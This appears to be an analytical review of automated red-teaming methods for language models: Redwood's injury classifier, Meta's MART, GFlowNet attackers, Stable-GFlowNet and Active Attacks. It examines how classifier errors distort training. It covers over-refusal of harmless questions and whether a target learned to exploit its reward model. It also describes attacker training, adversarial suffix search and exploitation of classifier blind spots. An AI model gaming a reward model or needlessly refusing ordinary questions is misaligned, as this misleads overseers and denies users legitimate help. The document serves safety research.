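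The tool helped much less than an early informal trial had indicated. In that trial, one contractor needed 20 minutes per successful attack with word suggestions and managed only one in three and a half hours without them, a tenfold difference. In the later comparison, the whole tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

The final classifier flagged 2,445 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set, a true-positive rate of about 99.9%. The researchers could measure this rate because people had labelled the whole test set, including the snippets that the classifier did not flag. The classifier also flagged about 23,900 of the 97,586 harmless snippets, so its precision was low, with only about 9% of flagged snippets being injurious.

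This hardly hurt the filter, because the generator could write another sentence. The system rejected 50–60% of the proposed sentences, so it needed 2 to 2.5 attempts on average. Readers preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half. For 13 of 5,000 prompts, the final filter rejected all 100 attempts, so the system returned nothing.

Such a strict filter does little harm to stories because they can continue in many ways. Filan contrasted them with Go, where a player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that the filter would hurt performance much more on tasks with less freedom.

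The filter also works less well on prompts that tend to produce injurious completions. If 90% of a prompt's completions were injurious and the classifier had the same error rates as on the whole test set, about 1% of the completions it accepted would be injurious, compared with 0.003% for the average test snippet. Such prompts also need more attempts to get an accepted completion, and the classifier could miss an injury on each attempt. To allow for this, the researchers used 100 fresh samples per prompt to estimate the share $p$ of completions that the classifier accepted, and weighted the prompt by $1/p$. The estimated injury rates in the table above include this correction. Each rate is based on only two misses, so the difference between 0.003% and 0.002% is not meaningful.

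### Training on what the classifier flags

Now suppose a developer wanted a collection of injurious sentences and took the ones that the same classifier flagged in the same test set.

| | Keep the unflagged snippets as harmless | Keep the flagged snippets as injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets selected | about 73,700 | about 26,350 |
| Label errors | 2 | about 23,900 |
| Share of label errors | 0.003% | 91% |

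Both columns use the same classifier, threshold and stories. When the classifier wrongly flags a sentence, the first developer needs another sentence from the generator, while the second gets a false training example. The second developer's collection would contain almost ten harmless sentences for every injurious one, so a model trained to refuse such requests would mostly learn to refuse ordinary fiction.

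The errors would probably also be concentrated in certain subjects, which the model might then learn to avoid entirely. One version of the filter rejected all 100 completions for each of two prompts, one listing the ingredients of a magic potion and the other explaining what determines eye colour. Some of these completions probably didn't describe an injury.

Enriching the pool to the 10% base rate of Redwood's training set would raise precision only to about 31%, assuming the same error rates. The real figure might be lower, because rules that search for swords and slicing also find many harmless sentences that resemble injuries. To reach 90% precision at the test set's base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.3%, almost ninety times lower than it was. Developers could achieve this by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more injuries.

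The low precision matters much less if people check the flagged snippets. Labellers would read about 26,350 snippets instead of 100,033 and find all but two of the injuries. This is a good way to collect the kinds of injury that a classifier already recognises, but it can't uncover those the classifier misses, which is why Redwood's attackers worked with low-scoring snippets.

### What Redwood withdrew

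Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview with Filan, published in August 2022. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under Ziegler's username a month later, gave a fuller reassessment. It retracted the positive tone of Redwood's original blog post about the project, which had given a misleading impression of how much the team had achieved. The measurements still stood, but the team had fallen well short of its goal of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell.

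Blatant failures also remained. A Redwood researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to construct a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

A further check showed that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of those in the training set as injurious. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising the style of these attacks, which could lead the classifier to flag more text in that style without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. If so, the doubled attack times overstate how robust it became, because the contractors in the final test used the same methods as those who wrote the training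 attacks.

Part of the problem was how the team chose its examples. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they wrote vague and indirect injuries, and the training data contained few blatant ones that the classifier had missed. Human labels corrected the classifier's errors on the submitted snippets but couldn't add kinds of attack that nobody had submitted. The 0.05 limit for submissions was also more than twenty times as high as the final threshold, so some of the selected attacks may have had scores that the finished filter would have rejected anyway.

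dmz proposes rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures they can find, and retraining the classifier after many small batches. The team had retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury. In the interview, he said he would now test against a narrow definition and train against a wider one, which would leave a margin of safety. One of the two test snippets that the final classifier missed ends with a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting, which might mean only that he had been drunk.

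These remedies still depend on someone producing an example of each failure. Ziegler and colleagues hoped that relaxed adversarial training would remove this requirement by letting an attacker describe a situation in which the model would fail without writing the actual input. Redwood worked on the theory for a while, but Greenblatt recalls in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt) that it "didn't go anywhere".

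## MART: a safety reward model selecting data over four rounds

Redwood paid people to check every candidate attack. In November 2023, researchers at Meta described Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming (MART), which uses scores from two reward models for almost all of this checking. People wrote the first attacks and rated the finished model, and the reward models made every selection in between.

MART is no longer a current method. It used scores to filter examples for fine-tuning, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. MART is still worth studying because Ge and colleagues published human ratings alongside the reward model's, which lets us bound how often the reward model was right.

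### The selection rule

The attacker and the target both started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model. The team fine-tuned it on about 3,850 ordinary questions and answers. People had also written about 2,400 adversarial prompts without answers, each with a category of harm, such as illegal activities, and a style of attack. The team kept 752 of these prompts as a test set called SafeEval and used the rest to train the attacker. The attacker learned to take one prompt and write another of the same category and style.

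Each round then went as follows.

1. The attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered each new prompt, normally once.
3. A safety reward model scored each prompt and answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and a helpfulness reward model gave a second score.
4. If the safety score was below the attacker's threshold, the prompt entered the attacker's training set, paired with the older prompt it came from.
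5. If the safety score was above the target's safety threshold and the helpfulness score was above a threshold of its own, the answer entered the target's training set.
6. The team fine-tuned each model on its own set.

MART discarded pairs that met neither condition. The list of swear words mentioned earlier scored 0.02 for safety, so it counted as a successful attack. The refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, too low for the target's set. One answer that qualified responded to a question about what people who want to skip their taxes would ask an accountant. It warned that not paying taxes is illegal, then suggested questions about legal deductions, and scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

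Under this rule, when the target gives only one answer per prompt, a successful attack adds nothing to the target's training set, because the only answer is harmful. The target therefore trains on attacks it has already answered safely. It benefits from its failures only indirectly, when the attacker writes variations on them in the next round and the target answers some of those safely.

Ge and colleagues departed from the one-answer rule twice. In the first round, when few answers passed both thresholds, they also collected answers that the target gave after an added instruction to be safe. They later dropped the instruction because it made the improved target too cautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and picked one at random from those that passed. Both changes could produce a useful training example from a prompt that had drawn an unsafe answer.

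### What each kind of error does

In MART, wrongly flagging a safe answer affects the training of both the attacker and the target. If the target correctly explains how to kill a frozen program and the answer gets a low safety score, the prompt enters the attacker's training set as a successful attack, and the target's training set loses a good answer. MART doesn't pair flagged prompts with refusals, so the target doesn't directly learn to refuse the question. But if the reward model gives low scores to every plain answer about killing programs, the target has only unusually cautious answers to imitate.

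Missed harm also affects both models, since the target can learn to imitate the harmful answer and the attacker gets no credit for the prompt that produced it. The helpfulness threshold offers little protection, because a harmful answer can be very helpful to the person who asked. The list of swear words scored 0.61 for helpfulness, more than twice the refusal's score. The threshold can even raise the share of harmful answers. Suppose 1,000 answers pass the safety threshold and 20 of them are harmful. If the helpfulness threshold then removes half of the safe answers and a tenth of the harmful ones, 18 of the remaining 508 are harmful, or 3.5% instead of 2%. Ge and colleagues added the helpfulness threshold to keep the target from becoming over-cautious, not to filter out harm.

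A harmful answer with a middling score is less of a problem, because neither model trains on it if the score falls between the attacker's threshold and the target's. The gap between the thresholds also excludes some real attacks and some good answers.

### Four rounds of falling rates

To track progress, the team counted an answer as a violation if its safety score was below 0.5. The table gives the share of violations among answers to SafeEval, to 2,312 adversarial prompts from a public Anthropic collection, and to the prompts the attacker wrote in each round.

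| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On SafeEval, the number of flagged answers fell from 236 to 36. The attacker also improved. In round 2, its new prompts drew slightly more flagged answers than in round 1, even though the target did better on both fixed test sets. After round 2, the target improved faster than the attacker.

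Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because only about a tenth of new attacks still worked, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. This shortage affects the attacker most directly, since it is trained only on successful attacks. As real successes become rarer, attacks wrongly flagged as successful also make up a larger share of the apparent successes. Stopping at round 4 therefore shows that this attacker had run short of training data, but does not establish that the target had few weaknesses left. Ge and colleagues expected further gains to require attacks from outside the loop, written by people or found by other methods.

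The team had already tried one other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. These strings drew the most flagged answers in the first round but lost much of their effect once the team had fine-tuned the target. Training on them also did little to improve safety on SafeEval, where the attacks are in ordinary language. Some of their early lead may have come from wrong flags, since such strings can produce confused answers that classifiers misread. An attacker that saw examples of successful prompts but was never trained further drew the fewest flagged answers, and the target that trained against it ended up the least safe.

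Measured helpfulness changed little. Scores on 480 ordinary questions were 3–4% lower after round 4 than after round 1, and scores on a public set of 805 instructions barely changed. The people who wrote the 480 questions were told to avoid anything adversarial, so this test provides little evidence about harmless questions that look dangerous, which over-refusal affects most.

### Moving the thresholds

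In a separate experiment, the team varied the two thresholds for selecting the target's training data. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness gave the best results, but the target's safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable across settings. The 2024 published version of Ge and colleagues' paper gives the number of answers selected at each setting.

| Safety threshold | Answers selected | Helpfulness threshold | Answers selected |
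|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 688 | 0.0 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 652 | 0.2 | 540 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 0.4 | 272 |
| 0.7 | 390 | 0.6 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 272 | | |
| 0.9 | 146 | | |

Both halves of the table show 272 at the best setting, so the team apparently held one threshold at its best value while varying the other. If so, the helpfulness threshold of 0.4 rejected more than half of the answers that had passed the safety threshold (353 of 625).

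Ge and colleagues concluded that MART isn't sensitive to the choice of threshold, and that a small, clean training set can do as well as a larger one. Part of the explanation may be that lowering the safety threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 added only 36 answers, so even the most permissive training set contained few answers that the reward model would have flagged.

The experiment also can't reveal the most damaging errors, which are harmful answers that score as safe. A harmful answer that scores 0.95 passes every safety threshold in the table, and a target model that learns to imitate it will produce answers that probably also score well. The team measured the results with the same two reward models, so measured safety could stay flat even if the number of such answers changed.

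### Human ratings of the same models

Ge and colleagues wrote that rewarding the target for high scores might encourage it to exploit the reward model, and they asked people to flag harmful answers from MART and four other models. One of the four, Vanilla, was the target before any adversarial training.

| Model | SafeEval, people | SafeEval, reward model | Anthropic Harmless, people | Anthropic Harmless, reward model |
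|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
| MART after round 4 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

These are totals, so they don't show which answers the people and the reward model agreed on. If the human labels are correct, though, the totals limit how many of the reward model's flags could have been right. Before training, people found 17.2% of the SafeEval answers harmful and the reward model flagged 31.4%. If it flagged every harmful answer, 55% of its flags (17.2/31.4) were right, and if it missed any, the share was lower. On Anthropic Harmless, at most 45% were right.

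SafeEval prompts come from the same collection as the attacker's initial training prompts. If the reward model made similar errors on the attacker's own prompts, close to half or more of the attacker's early "successes" were failed attacks.

After training, the discrepancy on SafeEval reversed. People found 8.0% of the answers harmful, but the reward model flagged only 4.8%. It therefore missed at least 40% of the harmful answers (3.2 of the 8.0 percentage points), and more if any of its flags were wrong.

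Could one pair of error rates explain both results? With $t$ as the true-positive rate and $f$ as the false-positive rate, the formula for the flagged share gives one equation for the target before training and one for the target afterwards:

$$0.314 = 0.172\,t + 0.828\,f$$

$$0.048 = 0.080\,t + 0.920\,f$$

Solving them gives a $t$ of 271% and an $f$ of −18%, which is impossible, so the reward model must have had different error rates on the two versions of the target. Before training, $f$ was at least 17%, the rate needed to account for the flags even if $t$ were 100%. After training, it was at most 5.2%, the rate if every flag was wrong. The false-positive rate therefore fell by more than two-thirds, although the reward model stayed the same.

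Wrong flags made up at least 14.2 percentage points of the flagged rate at the start and at most 4.8 points at the end. The drop in wrong flags therefore accounts for at least 9.4 of the 26.6 points by which the flagged rate fell, or more than a third of the apparent progress.

Style is one plausible explanation. The untrained target may have answered sensitive but innocent questions bluntly, and the reward model may have flagged those answers as harmful. Fine-tuning on answers like the one about taxes would teach the target to begin with a warning. The reward model would then stop flagging many safe answers, but it might also miss harmful answers that begin with the same kind of warning. Testing this would require human labels on individual answers, sorted by whether they contain such a warning.

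### Whether MART learned to fool its reward model

A target that trains on high-scoring answers will learn whatever the reward model overrates. The undercount on SafeEval is consistent with this, but the other models in the table show the same pattern. By the same calculation, the reward model missed at least 49% of ChatGPT's harmful answers and 52% of GPT-4's. OpenAI didn't train those models against Meta's reward model, so they couldn't have learned its weaknesses. For Llama 2-Chat, which Meta did train with a safety reward model of this kind, the figure is 50%.

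MART's minimum of 40% doesn't stand out among these figures. Harmful answers from safer models may be harder to recognise because the blatant ones are already gone. On Anthropic Harmless, the reward model still flagged more of MART's answers than people did. The human comparison therefore doesn't prove that MART learned to fool its reward model, but it doesn't rule that out either, because the figures are only lower limits and MART's true share of missed harm could be far above the others'.

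Human error could also explain some of the undercount. The final rates on SafeEval mean that people flagged about 60 answers and the reward model flagged 36. The difference would disappear if people had wrongly flagged 24 of the roughly 716 answers the reward model didn't flag, or 3.4%. Ge and colleagues don't report how often their raters agreed. The gap before training is much harder to explain this way, because people would have had to miss more than a hundred harmful answers.

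The measured reduction in violations also depends on the judge. Ge and colleagues report that MART reduced violations on SafeEval by 84.7% according to the reward model and by 53.7% according to human evaluators. On Anthropic Harmless, the table implies reductions of 74% and 60%, respectively. The human evaluations confirmed that the target had become much safer, but on SafeEval the share of its initial violations that remained was more than twice what the 84.7% figure implies. The paper's abstract gives only the 84.7% figure.

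Ge and colleagues were reassured that people and the reward model ranked the five models in the same order on both test sets, with Vanilla worst and Llama 2-Chat best. This is good evidence that the reward model can compare models that are far apart in safety. Data selection also requires it to be accurate on individual answers, since each one is kept or dropped based on its own score. The reward model could rank five models correctly and still misjudge many answers.

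### What the reward model's published accuracy measures

Ge and colleagues first wrote that they had used Meta's existing Llama 2 reward models, but in the published version they wrote that they had trained reward models using the Llama 2 method. Meta's figures may therefore describe a closely related model rather than MART's safety reward model itself.

That reward model picked the answer people preferred 64.5% of the time on Meta's own safety comparisons and 74.7% of the time on Anthropic Harmless. These accuracies measure how well it ranks two answers to the same prompt, not what share of its flags are correct or what share of harmful answers it misses. Suppose a safe answer to a question about drugs scores 0.45 and a harmful one 0.20, while a safe answer to a question about taxes scores 0.90 and a harmful one 0.70. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 would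 reject the safe answer about drugs and accept the harmful one about taxes.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless relied on pairwise accuracy to evaluate their safety reward model. The model reached 72.5% on Anthropic Harmless, close to Meta's result, and they concluded that its scores could effectively indicate safety in conversations.

An experiment in *Llama 2* shows that one kind of accuracy can improve much more than the other. Meta added a term to the reward model's training loss so that the model learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, as well as to rank them. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5, the cutoff that MART later used, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

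That 90.4% is a true-positive rate, and on MART's final SafeEval answers the rate was at most 60%. If MART used the same reward model that Meta had tested, the model recognised far less of the harm in MART's answers than in Meta's test answers. Meta had warned that a reward model's accuracy can decline when the chat model's answers change, and MART's four rounds changed those answers without new human comparisons to update the reward model.

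Meta also reports the reward model's precision at a much stricter threshold of 0.15, where 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. It caught 55% of unsafe answers at that threshold. The high base rate of unsafe answers helps explain this precision, since 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons as a whole were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the false-positive rate was about 5%. With the same error rates, precision would be 68% on the Vanilla target's SafeEval answers and 47% on MART's final ones.

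### How later methods changed the selection

Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024) built their own version of MART in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* and tried to improve its selection. Their first method, DART, kept a new attack only if it differed enough from those already chosen. It trained the target model on prompts that the model had defended against exactly once in several attempts, on the theory that the model learns most from borderline cases. By human ratings on Anthropic Harmless, DART reduced harmful answers by 53.4%, compared with 41.7% for their version of MART.

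Selecting borderline cases can also concentrate harmful answers that the classifier missed. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer every time and the classifier catches 90% of these answers. In ten attempts, there is a 39% chance that exactly one answer will pass as safe. The prompt would then look borderline, as if the target had answered it safely once, and the target would train on that harmful answer.

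Jiang and colleagues found that the reward model mattered more than the selection rule. They had noticed many wrong labels in the public Anthropic data they used to train their reward model, and relabelled part of it by hand. The table shows the share of answers that people rated as violations after adversarial training with each version of the reward model.

| Reward model's training data | Reward model's accuracy | Violations after MART | Violations after DART |
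|---|---|---|---|
| 42,573 original examples | 55.8% | 35% | 32.7% |
| 3,000 relabelled examples | 64.1% | 24.3% | 20.7% |
| 7,837 relabelled examples | 65.3% | 20% | 16% |

Changing from MART to DART lowered the rate by two to four points. Replacing the original reward model with the best relabelled one lowered it by 15 points or more under either method, with less than a fifth as much data. Reward model accuracy and safety rose together here, so accuracy can help developers compare reward models, even though it doesn't measure the error rate at a given threshold.

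The later version of the method, APRT, trains only an attacker. It counts a prompt as a success only if the target's answer is both unsafe and helpful. This should remove some wrong flags, such as those on confused text, but not one on a useful answer about frozen programs.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) compare conversations' scores instead of applying thresholds. Their attacker and target hold conversations of up to five turns. The researchers sample alternative replies at a chosen turn, continue each conversation to its end, and score the result. The highest- and lowest-scoring conversations form a training pair, and the target learns to favour the reply that led to the better one.

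Forming a pair doesn't require a cutoff between safe and harmful, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons. But the method produces a pair even when both conversations are harmful or both are harmless. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples also favours conversations that the reward model has scored far too high or far too low.

After three rounds of training on the chat model Zephyr-7B, MTSA's attacker succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% after the researchers' version of MART and 74.5% before training. The test favoured MTSA because its target model had trained against earlier versions of that attacker. On BeaverTails, a set of single questions, the difference was smaller, with harmful rates of 11.5% for MTSA and 15.5% for MART.

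Unlike Ge and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also tested over-refusal. In their table, wrong refusals on XSTest fall from 28.3% before training to 25.5% with MART and 23.1% with MTSA. But in the text they report a 5.62% increase for MTSA, so it's unclear whether MTSA reduced over-refusal.

All of these methods leave the judge unchanged while the target learns. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds an evaluator as a third role in the training loop, on the grounds that fixed evaluators can't provide reliable safety training over the long term. MART's human ratings support this concern, since its reward model's error rates changed greatly in only four rounds. An evaluator that keeps learning still needs a source of correct labels, and if that source is another model, that model's mistakes enter the loop instead.

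## Attacker models trained to raise a classifier's score

MART's attacker learned by imitating prompts that had already worked, so the reward model could only choose among prompts that the attacker wrote. Other methods use reinforcement learning to train the attacker to raise a classifier's score directly. Such an attacker moves towards whatever scores highest, including harmless exchanges that the classifier mistakes for harmful ones.

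Suppose an untrained attacker writes 100,000 prompts. The target gives harmful answers to 1,000 of them, and the classifier scores each of those answers 0.9. Another 100 prompts are harmless but hit a blind spot in the classifier, which scores the answers 0.95. The remaining 98,900 are harmless and score 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags 1,100 prompts with a precision of 91% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. But if developers train the attacker to get the highest possible score, it will end up writing only blind-spot prompts, and precision will fall to zero even though the classifier hasn't changed. The classifier's error rate on ordinary prompts doesn't predict its errors on prompts optimised against it.

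Attackers trained this way tend to settle on a single solution. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train an attacker against Google's Gemma 2B chat model. The attacker ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts drew flagged answers from Gemma 98% of the time, but never from nine of the ten other models tested. Even if that one prompt exposed a real weakness, a target trained on it would learn very little.

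### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Lee and colleagues wanted an attacker that spreads its effort over many prompts. Newer versions have since overtaken their method, but they build on its design. The attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with twice the reward should appear twice as often. The reward for a prompt $x$ is

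$$R(x) = s(x)^{1/\beta} \times p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x)$ is the geometric mean of the classifier's scores for five answers to the prompt. The second factor measures naturalness. It uses the probability that a copy of the attacker, saved before this training, gives to the prompt. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 1, so the classifier's score counts to the tenth power.

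In the example with 100,000 prompts, leaving naturalness aside, sampling prompts in proportion to the tenth power of their score would produce about 85% real attacks and 15% blind-spot prompts. That is a much higher share of real attacks than an attacker that only maximises the score would produce, but lower than the 91% from a plain threshold.

Taking the geometric mean of the scores for five answers filters out the classifier's occasional errors but not its systematic ones, which do the most damage in training. If four answers score 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.01, the mean is only 0.39. A harmless prompt therefore gets little reward if the classifier wrongly flags it only occasionally, but it keeps the full reward if the classifier misjudges it every time.

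To train the attacker, Lee and colleagues minimised

$$\big(\log Z + \log p(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the attacker's current probability of writing the prompt and $Z$ is a constant that the training also has to learn. The loss is zero when $p(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional sampling they wanted.

The attacker was GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections, then trained it as a GFlowNet for 5,000 steps. During this training, they stored the prompts it wrote that had a classifier score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100. Finally, they took the fine-tuned model from before the GFlowNet training and trained it to imitate the stored prompts, weighting them all equally.

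Against a Llama 2 chat model, the search yielded 9,021 stored prompts, and about 63% of the retrained attacker's prompts drew flagged answers. Against Gemma 2B, the imitation step raised that share from 12% to 85% and took two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the GFlowNet training. The imitation step weights stored prompts equally, so a prompt scoring 0.71 counts as much as one scoring 0.99. This weakens the pull towards the highest scores, but prompts that the classifier mistakenly scores above 0.7 still enter the training data.

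For the safety tuning, the researchers took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and had Gemma write a refusal to every prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The copy trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other five copies withstood the GFlowNet attacks.

This step involved no further selection by score. About 15% of the attacker's prompts didn't draw flagged answers from Gemma, so roughly 150 of the 1,024 refusals were probably paired with prompts that had exposed no weakness. Many of those prompts may have been harmful requests that Gemma already refused. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed after the tuning, but these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning and don't measure over-refusal.

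### When the highest scores are mistakes

Lee and colleagues warn that the balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. If $\beta$ is much smaller, the attacker will probably write prompts from "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", meaning peaks in the score where there is no real harm. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, the score is raised to the hundredth power. In the earlier example, a score of 0.95 would then count more than 200 times as much as a score of 0.9, and only 4% of the attacker's prompts would be real attacks.

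The naturalness term is meant to keep the attacker away from spurious peaks in the classifier's score, on the assumption that prompts there look unnatural. At the chosen settings, this term can outweigh everything else in the reward. Two of the paper's sample prompts have almost the same toxicity score, but their log-probabilities are −83 and −26. The reward for the more natural prompt is about $10^{25}$ times as high, so the attacker would almost never write the other, even though both are grammatical.

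This check does not catch the classifier's errors on fluent text. The researchers replaced Llama Guard, a moderation classifier from Meta, with an older hate-speech classifier and trained the attacker against the Llama 2 chat model again. The attacker learned to write prompts that the target refused. In four published examples, the hate-speech classifier scores the exchange between 0.72 and 0.96 even though the target politely declines. Llama Guard gives the same exchanges 0.02 or less. The older classifier may have been reacting to hostile words in the prompts, some of which the refusals repeat.

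All four scores are above the 0.7 needed for storage, so the method would have kept these exchanges as successful attacks. Training the target on them would do little harm, since the requests were objectionable and the target already refused them. But the search for attacks would suffer, because an attacker that gets full reward for drawing refusals is not trained to find anything else. More refusal training cannot fix the problem, because the classifier flags the refusals themselves.

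Two attackers trained with reinforcement learning failed in the same way with this classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard for all safety-trained targets and kept the hate-speech classifier for two older targets without safety training. This choice makes sense if targets without safety training rarely refuse, because the classifier would then have few refusals to misread. The hate-speech classifier's false-positive rate depends on the target, as MART's did.

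### Keeping gibberish out

Nonsense text causes a different problem because toxicity classifiers give it more or less random scores of about 0.2 to 0.3, according to Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) in *Stable-GFlowNet*. These scores are too low to count as successful attacks, but a GFlowNet samples prompts in proportion to reward, so many low-scoring prompts can outweigh a few high-scoring ones. If there were 1,000 real attacks scoring 0.9 and a million nonsense strings scoring 0.25, sampling in direct proportion to the score would produce nonsense more than 99% of the time. Gibberish can also mislead an attacker that only maximises the score, because 0.25 is higher than the near-zero scores of a well-defended target's ordinary answers.

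Kwon and colleagues made three changes. They first removed the constant $Z$, which is hard to learn and makes training unstable, by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

Because $Z$ is the same for both prompts, it cancels. The loss is zero for every pair only when the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward, which is the same ideal result as before.

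However, comparing two prompts combines the noise in both rewards. The same prompt can get different scores on different tries because the target's answers vary. The researchers therefore ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by no more than a threshold, which they set to 0.5, so the attacker learns from a pair only if one reward is more than about 1.65 times the other. This filters out small random differences, but it doesn't filter out a harmless prompt that consistently scores 0.9, because that prompt is as far above the rest as a real attack with the same score.

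Finally, they give no reward to unnatural text, meaning prompts whose seven least likely tokens (words or pieces of words) have an average log-probability below a threshold. The best threshold was around −10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 22,000 for those tokens. At −20 or lower, the rule excluded too little and the attacker found no successful prompts. A limit on the log-probability of the whole prompt, like the one Lee and colleagues used for storage, penalises long prompts and those with rare names.

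To see which changes mattered, the researchers grouped similar successful prompts among 1,024 samples and counted each group as one attack. The attacker and target were small Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters each.

| Rule for naturalness | Original loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the reward by the prompt's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
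| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Without any rule, both attackers kept producing gibberish and found no attacks. Replacing the probability factor with a simple minimum improved results the most, and the pairwise loss improved them further. Ignoring small differences then raised the number of distinct attacks from 108 to 121 and the attack success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%. The pairwise loss has no special advantage by itself, since a simpler version that replaced $Z$ with the average over a batch of prompts found 106 distinct attacks with a success rate of 91.4%.

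In the main comparison, Stable-GFlowNet found 134 distinct attacks and the older GFlowNet method about 18, though both had success rates above 90%. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were also more useful for defence. After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse them, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded only 0.75% of the time and the older method 0.03%. When they fine-tuned the target on the older method's attacks instead, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time.

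The researchers also found that the target's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60%, and took this as evidence that the target wasn't refusing everything. The stable score rules out a general collapse, but the target could still be refusing harmless questions that resemble attacks.

A second classifier, ShieldGemma, flagged 93.6% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, almost the same share as the Llama Guard version used to train the attacker. This makes it unlikely that the attacker was mainly exploiting quirks of one classifier, although the two could share errors. The paper also reports that the flagged share for Rainbow Teaming, which varies prompts across fixed topics and styles, dropped from 66.1% to 2.3% when the classifier changed. That comparison is doubtful, because another table lists only 38 successes in 1,024 attempts (3.7%) for Rainbow Teaming.

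Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes training robust to noisy scores but doesn't correct the classifier's own biases. The two filters detect unreliable scores through small score differences and odd wording, so they miss clearly worded harmless questions that the classifier always flags.

### Retraining the target during the search

In both GFlowNet methods, the target stays the same while the attacker searches, so the attacker can keep returning to weaknesses that are easy to find. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) retrain the target every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step search. Each time, they pair the prompts that have scored above a threshold with refusals and fine-tune the target on the pairs. They also reset the attacker to its starting point and empty its memory of earlier prompts. The old attacks no longer earn much reward, so the new attacker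 has to find different ones.

A final attacker is trained on the prompts from all rounds and generates the prompts used to safety-tune the target. This avoids tuning the target on one round after another, which might make it forget what it learned in the first. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

The table gives the share of attacks blocked, averaged over four targets. The last column covers six attack methods.

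| Target fine-tuned on | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | All six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| GFlowNet prompts | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| Active Attacks prompts | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Every target looks safer in the last column than in the other two because that column includes two weak attack methods that even the untrained targets blocked 98% of the time. The gain is clearest in the middle column, where more than a quarter of the new attacks still worked after training on GFlowNet prompts.

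Yun and colleagues emphasise a more dramatic comparison on a Qwen target. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version trained on Active Attacks, a ratio of more than 400. The 31.28% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so the ratio is too uncertain to mean much. The direction of the result is believable, since the other three targets showed it too.

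Some of the published "attacks" are harmless. One is a question about the treatment for tetanus, which the Qwen target answered correctly. Two others are about keeping other people off one's own network and about Spanish law on assault. Llama Guard 2, which supplied the reward, classified all three as "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. It may have applied its policy correctly to the tetanus question. But this method turns flagged prompts into training examples for refusal, and few developers would want their model to refuse that question.

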